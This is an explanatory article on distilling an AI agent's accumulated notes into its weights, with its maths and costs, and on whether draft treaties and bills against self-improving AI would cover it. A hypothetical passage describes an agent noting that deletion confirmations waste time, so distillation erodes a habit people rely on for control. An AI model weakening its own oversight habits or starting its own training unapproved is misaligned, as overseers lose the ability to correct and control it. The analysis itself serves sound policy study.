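# Whether distilling an AI agent's accumulated context into its weights counts as prohibited self-modification

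## What does it mean to distil an agent's accumulated context into its weights?

Context distillation trains a language model to behave as it would with a certain text in its prompt, even when that text is absent. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2021, partly to avoid processing a long prompt at every request. In 2026 several groups applied it to the notes, logs and lessons that AI agents collect as they work. This can move what an agent has learned into the model's weights. Several proposed laws and treaties would ban or restrict AI that improves or modifies itself, largely from a fear that people would lose control of it. Most of the drafters did not have context distillation in mind, and whether their wording covers it depends a good deal on who carries out each step.

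### Weights, context and memory

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). A program draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are set during a training run, in which an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's probabilities with a target, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the mismatch, and makes those changes. Developers normally store the resulting weights and use them, unchanged, to answer everyone's requests.

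Context is the text a model reads when it produces an answer, such as instructions, files and earlier turns of a conversation. It changes the model's behaviour strongly and immediately, but its effect ends with the session. An agent, which is a model that can use tools and work through a task in many steps, gets around this by saving text to files and reading it again later. This text is the agent's memory. *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calls it token memory and contrasts it with parametric memory, which training writes into the weights. Token memory takes up room in the context and requires computation at every use, while parametric memory adds no text.

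*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways a system can keep adapting after its release by where the change is stored. At the first level, CL1, the system accumulates information over the turns of one session and loses it when the session ends, as an ordinary chatbot does. At CL2, the system writes to an external store and consults it in later sessions. Examples include chatbot memory features and agents' skill files. At CL3, experience after deployment changes the system's parameters. CL1 and CL2 are already in wide use, while CL3 is mostly limited to research.

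Distilling an agent's notes seems to carry information from CL2 to CL3. Pacchiardi and colleagues focus mainly on "continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience", which excludes one-off fine-tuning that a user starts and new versions that a provider releases. If a company distils its agent's notes every week and ships each result as a numbered release, the process fits the descriptions of both continuous adaptation and a series of provider releases. The taxonomy is designed for evaluators and gives no reason to prefer one description over the other.

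### A coding agent with three months of notes

A software company might use a coding agent on one large codebase. After each task, the agent adds a few lines to a notes file, such as which command runs the tests, which module breaks when someone changes the date parser, or what a reviewer objected to last time. After three months the file holds 200,000 tokens (about 150,000 English words), so it has grown by about 15,000 tokens a week. The agent's model has 50 billion active parameters, which are the weights used to compute any one token (some models have many more in total). Once a week, the notes are distilled into the model's weights using 20,000 practice answers of 1,000 tokens each.

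The example is invented, but its sizes are ordinary. Composer 2.5, a commercial coding model, has 32 billion active parameters out of 1.04 trillion and accepts up to 200,000 tokens of text, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A model with that limit could not read the whole notes file and a task together, which is one practical reason to store the notes elsewhere. The weekly practice answers total 20 million tokens, over a thousand times the length of the week's new notes. The weight updates take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, not counting the computation needed to generate the answers.

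### Six acts

Distilling an agent's notes into its weights involves six steps: writing the notes, selecting from them, producing the teacher's targets, starting the training run, approving the result and deploying it. A person, a script or the agent itself can perform each one.

In the example, the agent writes the memory while it works. A raw log of a coding session makes poor notes because it mixes reusable decisions with one-off identifiers, temporary file paths and long tool outputs (*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, 2026), so it has to be condensed. Dong, Ye and colleagues built a complete loop of this kind for two small text games (*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, 2026). They prompt the deployed model to read the record of a game it has just played and add one or two general lessons to its list. A person could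 instead write up each week's lessons, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same.

Selecting means choosing both which notes to use and which practice tasks the model will attempt. A note about renewing a certificate every January will have little effect on the weights unless a practice task brings up certificates, because reading the note changes what the model would write only on such tasks. Models can also produce the practice tasks. Yan and colleagues have a model generate questions from the document alone.

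Training uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is frozen and is given the selected notes along with each practice task, while the student is given only the task. At every position in an answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's, so no person has to label anything. In *Cortex* (2026), a system for repeated updates, the teacher is the model as it stood before each update. The training also mixes in generic questions with the model's own answers, to help preserve its other skills.

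Starting the run means launching a job on a cluster with the data, a number of steps and a learning rate. Researchers set this up in the published experiments. In a company, an engineer or a scheduled script might start the run, or the agent might do so if it has permission.

Approval means comparing the new weights with the old ones on some set of tests and deciding whether to use the new ones. A training loop can omit this step. Dong and colleagues fix the number of training steps in advance and send whatever weights result back to play, so nothing in the loop itself can reject a bad round.

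At deployment, the agent starts running on the new weights. These can be a complete new version of the model or, as in Yan and colleagues' work, a small adapter attached to an unchanged base model. The updated model then does the work and writes the following week's notes. Without this loop, distillation would be an ordinary training run on slightly unusual data.

### What the training computes

In the on-policy form of the method the student writes each practice answer itself, and the training compares it with the teacher at every token. The quantity to minimise is

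$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's weights, which are all that training changes. The task $x$ comes from the practice collection $D$, $c$ is the notes, and $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens that the student wrote after seeing only $x$. At position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written, $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the student's list of probabilities for the next token, and $\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})$ is the teacher's list, with the notes in its context. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two lists are. It is the sum of $p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ over every possible token $v$, where $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ the teacher's. It is measured in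 nats and is zero when the lists agree. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and the answers the student might write.

*Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides it by $|y|$, so that a long answer counts no more than a short one. To save computation, the latter paper also restricts the divergence to the 256 tokens with the highest probability under the student.

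One token is enough to see it work. Suppose a practice task asks the agent to run the tests, and the student's answer has reached the point where a command should appear. The notes contain a line to the effect that tests run with "make check". With that line in its context, the teacher gives the token "make" a probability of 0.9. The student has only the habits of its earlier training. It gives "make" 0.2 and spreads the other 0.8 over pytest, npm and the rest of the usual candidates. If "make" and "anything else" are the only two outcomes, the divergence is

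$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1}\approx-0.30+1.66=1.36\text{ nats.}$$

The only positive term in the sum comes from the alternatives to "make", to which the student gives a probability of 0.8 and the teacher 0.1, so training lowers their probability and raises that of "make". Once the student gives "make" 0.85, the sum is $0.85\ln\frac{0.85}{0.9}+0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.1}$, about 0.01 nats, and this position adds almost nothing to further training. The divergence over the full vocabulary is at least this large, because merging the alternatives into one outcome can only lower it. The agent will now usually start with "make" without a notes file. The weekly run repeats the comparison at 20 million positions.

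The formula has no term for whether the notes are correct. If the company had switched to another build tool but left the old line in the file, the student would learn "make" just as thoroughly.

In off-policy distillation, the older form, the teacher writes the practice answers. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) treats the source of the answer, $y$, as the only difference between off-policy and on-policy distillation. The source matters because a student that trains only on the teacher's answers gets no correction for the mistakes it makes when writing its own.

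### From a fixed prompt to a model's own lessons

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words long, to make a raw language model act like a polite and helpful assistant. To get the same behaviour without the prompt, they trained the model, over a large body of ordinary text, to match the probabilities it gave when the prompt was present. Ordinary training on the fourteen conversations would not quite have had the same effect, which they illustrate with a list of numbers. A model given the numbers 1 to 63 as context predicts 64 next. Training it on that list instead would not make it predict 64 at the top of a blank page, though it would continue the sequence if the counting started again.

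The result came close to the prompted model, which contractors preferred about 53% of the time when they compared the two. Askell and colleagues wrote that it might be interesting to repeat the process, which one could compare to giving the model "a long-term memory or pseudo-identity".

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) generalised the method in *Learning by Distilling Context*. They wrote that with context distillation "a language model can improve itself", which is the kind of wording that now causes the legal trouble. Their teacher and student start with identical weights and differ only in the text they are given. On ten language tasks, the student's score for overlap with reference answers, measured without instructions, rose from 9.0 before distillation to 34.7 after it. The teacher, which was given the instructions, scored 43.4. They compare the process to typing a friend's phone number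 until it becomes muscle memory.

Snell and colleagues trained a model to link index numbers to tasks, then shuffled the links and distilled again. When the practice inputs were well mixed, the new links replaced the old ones. When they were poorly mixed, the model guessed the task from the kind of text it saw and largely ignored the number. Later distillation can therefore overwrite earlier distillation. On a weekly schedule, distillation in week nine can correct what the model learned in week two, but it may also erase it by accident.

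In February 2026 Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research combined context distillation with on-policy training and applied it to lessons that a model had drawn from its own work. The model first writes solutions to 30 problems. The researchers then show it each problem with its own solution, without the correct answer, and ask for general lessons in a fixed list format. One mathematics lesson is that modular arithmetic often reveals a repeating cycle, which can save most of a computation. The researchers append each list to a document of at most 16,384 tokens for mathematics and 8,192 for games. Repeating this ten times with different random seeds produces 300 documents.

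For consolidation, a frozen teacher reads one of the documents and the student trains for 50 steps in batches of 128, which is about a third as many samples as in the coding agent's weekly run. The researchers either drew documents from the pool at random or tested every document on fresh problems and distilled the one that helped most. The table gives accuracy in per cent for documents chosen this second way. In Frozen Lake, the model crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle. In both, the model has to work out rules that the researchers left out of the prompt.

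| Task and model | No lessons | Lessons in context | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

The student scores higher than the same model given the lessons in its prompt, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the extra practice problems in training. Its lead over off-policy distillation is less secure than the table suggests. Each game test has 128 maps, so the 3.1-point lead on Frozen Lake is a difference of four maps, and the researchers kept whichever checkpoint scored best on the test itself. The rise from 6.3 to 38.3 is far too large for either issue to matter. The students lost less than a point on a separate test of following instructions, which suggests that training did little harm to their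 other abilities.

The choice of documents matters a lot. The Frozen Lake student averaged 26.5% with randomly drawn documents, nearly twelve points below its result with the best document. Condensing past solutions into lessons also helps. Putting raw solutions in the context lowered accuracy in mathematics from 75.1% to 70.5%, while extracted lessons raised it to 77.4%.

The teacher's weights also have to stay fixed. Sokoban accuracy was 18.8% when the teacher shared the student's changing weights, compared with 53.9% when the teacher was frozen. A slowly moving average of the student's weights can reduce the problem, according to work that the paper cites. The best-performing form of the procedure therefore already requires saving a copy of the model at the start of each run and keeping it unchanged.

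The same algorithm also works on text that didn't come from a model's own experience. Ye and colleagues distilled a ready-made system prompt for medical questions into Llama-3.1-8B and raised its accuracy from 68.4% to 76.7%. The mathematics is the same whether $c$ came from a developer or from the model.

Moving notes into the weights keeps much more of their benefit in some studies than in others. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports 59.9% with the memory in the weights, compared with 51.9% with it in context. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) kept 64.8% of the gain on software tasks. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), distillation added one point, while retrieval added 34.

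### Running it as a loop

In March 2026, Dong and colleagues, largely the same team, described a training loop that is the closest published match to the weekly coding agent. A model plays Frozen Lake or Sokoban on the user's side and the records go to a server. There, the model extracts lessons from the records, and a frozen copy teaches them to the student model. The updated model then goes back to play. Each round uses 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games and relies on the game's text messages, without human labels or game scores. Success rates rose from round to round, and by the third round one model's answers had shrunk to about 70% of their original length. The experiments used tiny puzzles and small models of at most eight billion parameters, so they show that the loop can run but give little evidence of how it would behave on a real codebase.

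An agent can improve more by distilling its own lessons than by distilling those of a larger model. In the paper, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 31.1% on Frozen Lake after distilling lessons from its own games, but only 22.7% with lessons from a model more than twice its size. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's lessons may describe strategies beyond the smaller one's ability. If this result holds more widely, a company that wants the best results will tend to let each agent write its own notes.

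Liu and colleagues at Salesforce made note-taking part of training. Their model attempts the same science questions and coding problems many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the model turns the scored attempts into three levels of memory. Experience memory holds the raw attempts, insight memory holds strategies and lessons for a single problem, and behaviour memory holds general habits abstracted from clusters of similar problems. A copy of the model that reads this memory acts as the teacher. The objective is the sum given above, with the checker's feedback or a successful attempt added to the teacher's context. Their paper, *Can Language Models Remember What They Learn?*, describes the memory as "a training scaffold, not a deployment dependency", since the finished model works without it.

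With Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 77.2% on the science test, against 74.4% for similar self-distillation without the accumulated memory. On code, the scores were 51.7 and 47.9. Liu and colleagues then tested the system with either the model or the memory frozen. With a fixed model and a memory that kept improving, the system scored 54.0% in science and 35.9 in code. With a changing model and a fixed memory, built once before the model's training began, it scored 65.0% and 47.5. The researchers conclude that memory and model have to change together.

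The fixed-memory score of 65.0%, though, is well below what the training achieves with no stored memory, so stale notes seem to have done harm. The variant that rebuilds the memory at each step and then discards it is a better baseline for measuring what lasting memory adds. It scored 75.7% in science and 48.1 in code, so by this measure lasting memory adds 1.5 points in science and 3.6 in code.

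The researchers limit their claim to repeated practice on a fixed set of problems, and all of that practice takes place before release. The product users would get could be entirely frozen in Pacchiardi and colleagues' sense, even though its lessons and its teacher both came from the model itself. Dong's loop, by contrast, learns from use after deployment. Learning from oneself and learning after release are separate properties, and the weekly coding agent has both.

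Commercial developers already use part of the procedure. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a short hint into the context at the point where the model could have behaved better, for instance before a bad tool call. The model with the hint then serves as teacher for the model without it. This is the same kind of objective, with a hint in place of three months of notes. By Cursor's account, the company constructs the hints during training, before the model reaches its users. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds some form of distillation throughout the training of the year's leading models, though the teachers are more often separate specialist models.

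## What do the proposed bans say, and does the procedure fall under their words?

Campaigners and legislators single out self-improving AI because once AI systems can do the work of building better ones, each generation may speed up the next. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that this feedback loop could produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. People would have little time to test one generation before it built another. The loop could also defeat other controls. A government that restricts computer chips relies on training staying expensive, but AI systems that do research could find ways to make it cheap.

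A coding agent that learns to type "make check" is far from this kind of self-improvement. Whether a ban would still cover it depends on which feature of self-improvement the drafters chose as the trigger. Some chose computation that changes a model's weights. Others chose changes that an AI makes without people, AI systems that build AI systems, or a level of ability that no system may reach. None of these proposals is law, and press accounts of the newest ones differ on important words.

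### Computation that changes weights

The most detailed proposal is a complete draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence. One version is online as a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI published another with a long commentary. In the second version, the United States and China would lead a coalition that locates the world's AI chips, limits training and restricts research. No government has adopted either version, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist.

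*Article II* defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. Context distillation optimizes parameters, so the weekly run clearly qualifies. The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the notes, who launched the job or whether the agent improved. An adapter probably qualifies too, since its numbers help determine how information passes through the network, which is how *Article II* describes parameters. Writing a notes file and reading it back does not qualify, because neither changes a parameter.

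Counting as a training run has few consequences by itself, because *Article IV* regulates runs according to how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without approval or oversight. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a government must report the run to an international agency before it starts, and above 10²⁴ the treaty would ban training.

A stricter ban, at 10²³ FLOP, applies to post-training, meaning any training after a model's initial large-scale training. The drafters also count all further work on models that existed before the treaty as post-training. The coding agent's model would almost certainly be one of these older models. It has 50 billion active parameters, so training it on about 3.3 trillion tokens would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers now commonly train models of that size on several times as much text. Scher and colleagues say they set the lower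 limit because nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but large modifications to those models can still be prevented.

### How large a modification is the weekly run?

The 6 × 10¹⁸ operations for the weight updates are not the whole cost. The student also has to write the practice answers, and the teacher has to read those answers along with the notes. Running a model without changing it costs about two operations per active parameter per token, a third of the cost of training on the same token. The total is roughly

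$$C\approx 6ND+2ND+2N(D+R)=10ND+2NR$$

Here $N$ is the number of active parameters (5 × 10¹⁰), $D$ is the number of tokens in the practice answers (2 × 10⁷), and $R$ is the number of tokens of notes the teacher reads over the whole run. The part that doesn't depend on the notes, $10ND$, is 10¹⁹.

$R$ depends on how the engineers set up the teacher. If the notes come first in its context, a program can process them once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every answer. Then $R$ is 200,000, the notes add 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the run still takes about 10¹⁹ operations in total. If the teacher rereads the whole file for each of the 20,000 answers, $R$ is four billion and the run takes about 4.1 × 10²⁰ operations. This is a high estimate, since in practice someone would select from the notes first.

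Both results leave out attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more operations per token as the text gets longer, and in a model with typical dimensions, including it might triple the larger result. Even then, the run would use about an eighth of the operations needed to reach the treaty's lowest threshold.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. The treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 such chips unmonitored. At the same speed, the weekly run would take about ten minutes in the form that uses less compute and about seven hours in the form that uses more. Under Article IV, the software company could therefore distil its agent's notes every week without telling anyone.

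### Does a year of weekly runs count as one?

The limits apply to "any training run", and none of the treaty's articles provides for adding together successive runs on one model. In the commentary, however, Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds as a matter of "the total operations used to train an AI", which sounds like a sum over the model's whole history. Taken literally, that sum would include the original training, which would put most older models over the limit before any further training. It would make more sense to count only post-training since the treaty took effect.

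If an inspector added up the weekly runs and the notes file stayed the same size, the form that reuses the stored notes would take a thousand weeks to reach the reporting threshold. The form that rereads them would reach that threshold in the twenty-fifth week and the ban's 10²³ threshold after nearly five years.

Where one run ends is also debatable. The drafters' examples of training include "iterative self-play", in which a model trains over many rounds of games against itself. Someone could likewise describe the weekly loop as a single process with pauses, because each updated model writes the notes for the next update. But separate jobs, run a week apart on new data, look more like separate runs. The paper's version of the treaty guards somewhat against abuse of this ambiguity by restricting research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds".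 That restriction could cover a company that splits one huge run into small ones, but it fits less well when a company trains weekly because its agent produces new notes every week.

For the coding agent, the reporting requirement would be a serious obstacle long before the ban. In the online version, the agency has 30 days to respond to a report and can extend that deadline. If it doesn't respond in time, the run is approved automatically. In the paper, American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training run in writing, on site, and check that it uses only techniques from an approved list. A company that had to repeat either process for every update could not keep to a weekly schedule.

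In the paper's version of the treaty, the head of the technical body could also change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council's member states agreed to keep it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If the thresholds fell at the same rate, the reporting threshold would reach the computation used by the rereading form of the weekly run in about three years, and that used by the less demanding form in a little over six.

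A deeper problem is that counting training operations leaves out the work of learning the lessons. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. The coding agent works for three months, reading files, trying commands and finding out what works. All of that is inference, which means running a trained model, and none of it adds to the count. The final 10¹⁹ operations only transfer the lessons. This omission is harmless for one company's codebase, but an agent could also use an enormous amount of inference to discover something important and then pass it on to its successor with very little training computation. Scher and colleagues recognize the general danger, and name future methods that make "much better use of inference or fine-tuning operations" as a major risk to their agreement.

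### Research into better methods

*Article VIII* restricts certain kinds of research and sets no minimum size. An international body would classify each restricted activity as either banned or controlled, meaning open to monitoring. The online version covers improvements to the methods behind frontier models if they would improve "model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Article II counts data generation, data curation and post-training among these methods, but excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting". The drafters don't define a frontier model.

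A company that runs a known recipe every week isn't improving a method, but the people who invented the recipe were. Ye and colleagues improved a training algorithm when they found that a frozen teacher works far better than one that shares the student's changing weights. Moving a long prompt into the weights also improves efficiency, because it saves computation at every later use. If the models involved count as frontier models, or if the method would help to build one, Ye and colleagues' research clearly falls under the online wording. The same could apply to the software company if its engineers began testing better ways to choose notes for training, since that is data curation.

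Scher and colleagues use much narrower words in the paper. They restrict research on general-purpose training only if it would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop such systems. They explicitly permit research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities. Small gains on box-pushing puzzles probably fall outside this wording, and a better way to teach a model one company's test commands almost certainly does. The experiments behind context distillation are therefore restricted under the other version of the treaty but probably allowed under this one, and the technique's weekly use is legal under both.

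### Changes an AI makes without people

Other drafters care less about the size of a change than about who controls it. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI, and agreed on a short list of red lines. Under one of these, no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The same rule covers an AI that creates new systems of similar or greater ability. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao were among the signatories. The statement is not binding, but it is unusually specific about what people must contribute.

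The scientists ask for both approval and assistance, so approval alone is not enough. If an engineer launches the weekly run and decides whether to use the result, the company has supplied both. A scheduled script is harder to classify. Someone approved the schedule, perhaps months ago, but it is doubtful whether that counts as explicit approval of an update based on notes that did not exist then. If the agent starts the run under a general permission, it arguably has approval but no assistance.

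The words "be able to" make the red line stricter than it first appears, because an agent with the credentials to launch a training job is able to improve itself even in the weeks when an engineer launches it. On a strict reading, the company crosses the line when it grants those credentials, before any training takes place. On a looser reading, only an actual run without people would count.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, plans to put a similar idea into American law with a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would outlaw AI models that "on their own" engage in recursive self-improvement or alter their basic goals, their containment or the means of switching them off. The activity would become legal only once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved it. The phrase "on their own" is a journalist's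 and may not appear in the bill, which Stan's outlet had not seen. The wording is based on CNBC's report of a summary that Khanna had provided.

In Stan's sentence, "on their own" could apply to both kinds of model or only to the second. If it applies only to the second, recursive self-improvement would be illegal however closely people supervised it. The weekly loop is recursive, because the model from week nine writes the notes used to train the model for week ten. But it may not be the kind of self-improvement Khanna has in mind, since the agent is getting better at one codebase and may stop improving once it knows that codebase well. If "on their own" applies to both, the procedure would probably be legal when an engineer runs it but not when an agent runs it alone.

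The part about objectives and controls could apply even to an agent that mostly takes notes on test commands. The agent might also record that asking for confirmation before it deletes files wastes time. Distilling that note would weaken a habit that people rely on to keep the agent under control, without anyone having decided to weaken it. Distillation cannot change an off switch or access permissions, which are outside the weights, but it can alter a trained tendency to respect them. It is impossible to tell from a summary whether such an accidental change would count as one the model made "on its own".

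Khanna's licensing scheme could affect the procedure more than the ban would. The new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and would license both their training and their deployment. People who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. If each licence covered one set of weights, a provider that updated its coding agent weekly would need 52 licences a year. A licence that covered a product and allowed updates would be far less of an obstacle.

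### AI that improves AI

A ban can also be based on what does the improving, regardless of computing power or autonomy. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, takes this approach and calls on governments to prohibit AIs that improve AIs. The plan identifies AI by its origin, using the term "found systems" for software found by a mathematical optimisation process rather than written by hand.

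The coding agent's model is a found system. It writes the notes, acts as the teacher and often supplies the practice tasks, and the result is another found system that does the same job better. Read literally, the ban therefore covers the weekly run even if an engineer checks every note and starts every job by hand. It would also cover using one model's notes to train a different model, which nobody would call self-modification.

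This definition is simple to apply because an inspector would not need to establish what anyone intended or how independently the agent acted. The main objection is that it covers too much. A small classifier that removes spam from training text is a found system, and so is a model that grades another model's answers. Hugging Face found distillation in wide use, so a literal ban would stop most current development along with the coding agent. People who want a general halt may not mind this. A regulator who wanted to stop only runaway loops would have to determine how much the AI contributed to each improvement, and would lose much of that simplicity.

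Two California state senators introduced bills aimed at the same process on 7 December 2026. One is Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cap the share of computing power that leading labs can devote to recursive self-improvement. The bill would also make the labs wait before using new models internally to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them.

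A day later, the same outlet's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) gave a different account. The emergency office could restrict the use of AI in AI research or delay the internal use of new models, but only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. Becker's one-sentence announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, mentions safeguards against "rapidly escalating AI capabilities" but does not mention self-improvement. If the second account is right, the act would place no limit on distillation until the office used its powers.

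On either account, a software company that distils its own agent is outside the bill unless it is one of the five labs. If one of the five offered weekly distillation to its customers, a cap on computing power would hardly affect a single customer's run, which uses 16 chips for a few minutes or hours. The waiting period could matter much more, because each week's model becomes the teacher for the next. If every update counts as a new model, any wait longer than a week would break the sequence. The lab could avoid this by using an older copy as the teacher and giving it the latest notes, perhaps with slightly worse results.

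The other bill, from Senator Jerry McNerney, would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) calls this a "temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence". A moratorium forbids even a small amount of the activity, so the definition matters even more here than in Becker's bill. Focal News gave two definitions on consecutive days, first that AI systems "build more capable successors" and then that AI can improve itself "without human intervention".

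The two definitions can give opposite results for a supervised agent. If an engineer starts every run and approves every new set of weights, the weekly loop does not meet the second definition. It may still meet the first, because the agent's notes and the old model's probabilities produce a successor that is more capable, at least on the company's codebase. Whether a gain on one codebase makes a model "more capable" may depend on what the code is for.

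An agent at a payroll software company learns about tax tables and date formats. If the agent instead worked on an AI lab's training code, its notes would record which settings make a training run fail and which shortcuts save computation. Distilling those notes would give the lab a model that is better at building the next model. Both companies would use the same six steps and formula, but only the lab would be doing what the legislators fear.

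A bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives directly addresses this difference. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* announces the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representative George Whitesides introduced with Pat Harrigan, a Republican. The bill provides for monitoring how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research and development without people. It prohibits nothing, so it does not settle whether the weekly run is lawful. But tests of that ability could distinguish the payroll agent from the one at the lab, even though the phrase "self-improving" can't be used to tell them apart.

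### What the model is able to do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, leaves self-improvement out of its definition of superintelligence. The bill would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, as MeriTalk reported, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse.

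Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. The second covers a system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government.

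Distilling an agent's context into its weights does not by itself meet either definition. Even a model that rewrote its own weights every hour would be legal if it stayed below the threshold, and a coding agent does not become superintelligent by learning one company's habits. However, the first definition is so broad that a strong general model might already meet it. In that case, the agent's original model would be illegal before any distillation.

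The words about easy modification do make distillation relevant. Distillation that takes ten minutes on 16 chips is an easy modification by most standards. If a few rounds could make a model superintelligent, the model would already count as superintelligent, even if no one ever ran them. This probably matters little for a single round. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the distilled models did only slightly better than the same models with the lessons in their prompts, so testing a model with its notes gives a fair idea of what one round could add. Testing with today's notes is a much weaker guide to a long series of rounds, in which each new model writes better lessons than the last.

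The temporary pause could affect the coding agent sooner than the permanent ban would. A weekly update to an existing model is AI development in the ordinary sense. Whether it is "advanced" depends on where the threshold is set, and on whether the threshold applies to the model a company starts with or to the amount of work the company then does on that model. If it applies to the starting model, even a tiny update to a powerful model would have to wait for the new regulator.

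### Results for the coding agent

The table gives the result for one weekly run. "Caught" means the proposal would prohibit or restrict the run, and "unclear" means the answer depends on a definition that the available wording does not settle.

| Proposal | Trigger | Wording and status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty, Article IV | Post-training above 10²³ FLOP banned; reports required from 10²² | Full draft; no government has adopted it | Not caught, at 10¹⁹ to about 4 × 10²⁰ |
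| MIRI treaty, Article VIII, online version | Research that improves capabilities or efficiency | Full draft; no government has adopted it | Routine run not caught; work on better methods caught if it concerns frontier models |
| MIRI treaty, Article VIII, paper version | Research that brings superintelligence much closer or makes it far cheaper | Full draft; no government has adopted it | Not caught |
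| Beijing statement | AI able to improve itself without human approval and assistance | Scientists' statement; not binding | Not caught if only people can start the run; caught if the agent starts it alone; unclear for a script |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Recursive self-improvement; changes to a model's own objectives or controls | Press account of a summary; planned | Unclear |
| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI) | AI that improves AI | Campaign plan | Caught on a literal reading |
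| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (Becker) | Recursive self-improvement at five labs | Press accounts; introduced December 2026 | Not caught at other companies; unclear at the five |
| California moratorium (McNerney) | Development of recursive self-improvement | Press accounts; introduced December 2026 | Unclear |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar), permanent ban | Ability at or above human level across many tasks, or enough to disempower humanity | Official summary; put forward September 2026 | Not caught, unless the model already meets the definition |
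| The same act, temporary pause | Advanced AI development | Official summary; put forward September 2026 | Unclear |

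## If an agent may keep notes, what changes when they go into its weights?

Under the MIRI treaty, moving the coding agent's notes into its weights counts as training, but letting it read the same notes does not. The agent types "make check" either way, so anyone who wants a stricter rule for weights has to find some other difference that matters.

### The case for treating them alike

Distillation trains the agent to behave without its notes as it does when it reads them. If this worked perfectly on every possible task, the distilled agent would give each answer with the same probability as the agent with the notes file. It would have no new abilities, and a regulator who had tested the agent with its notes and found it acceptable would learn nothing more by testing the distilled one. On this view, the company has only changed where it stores the lessons.

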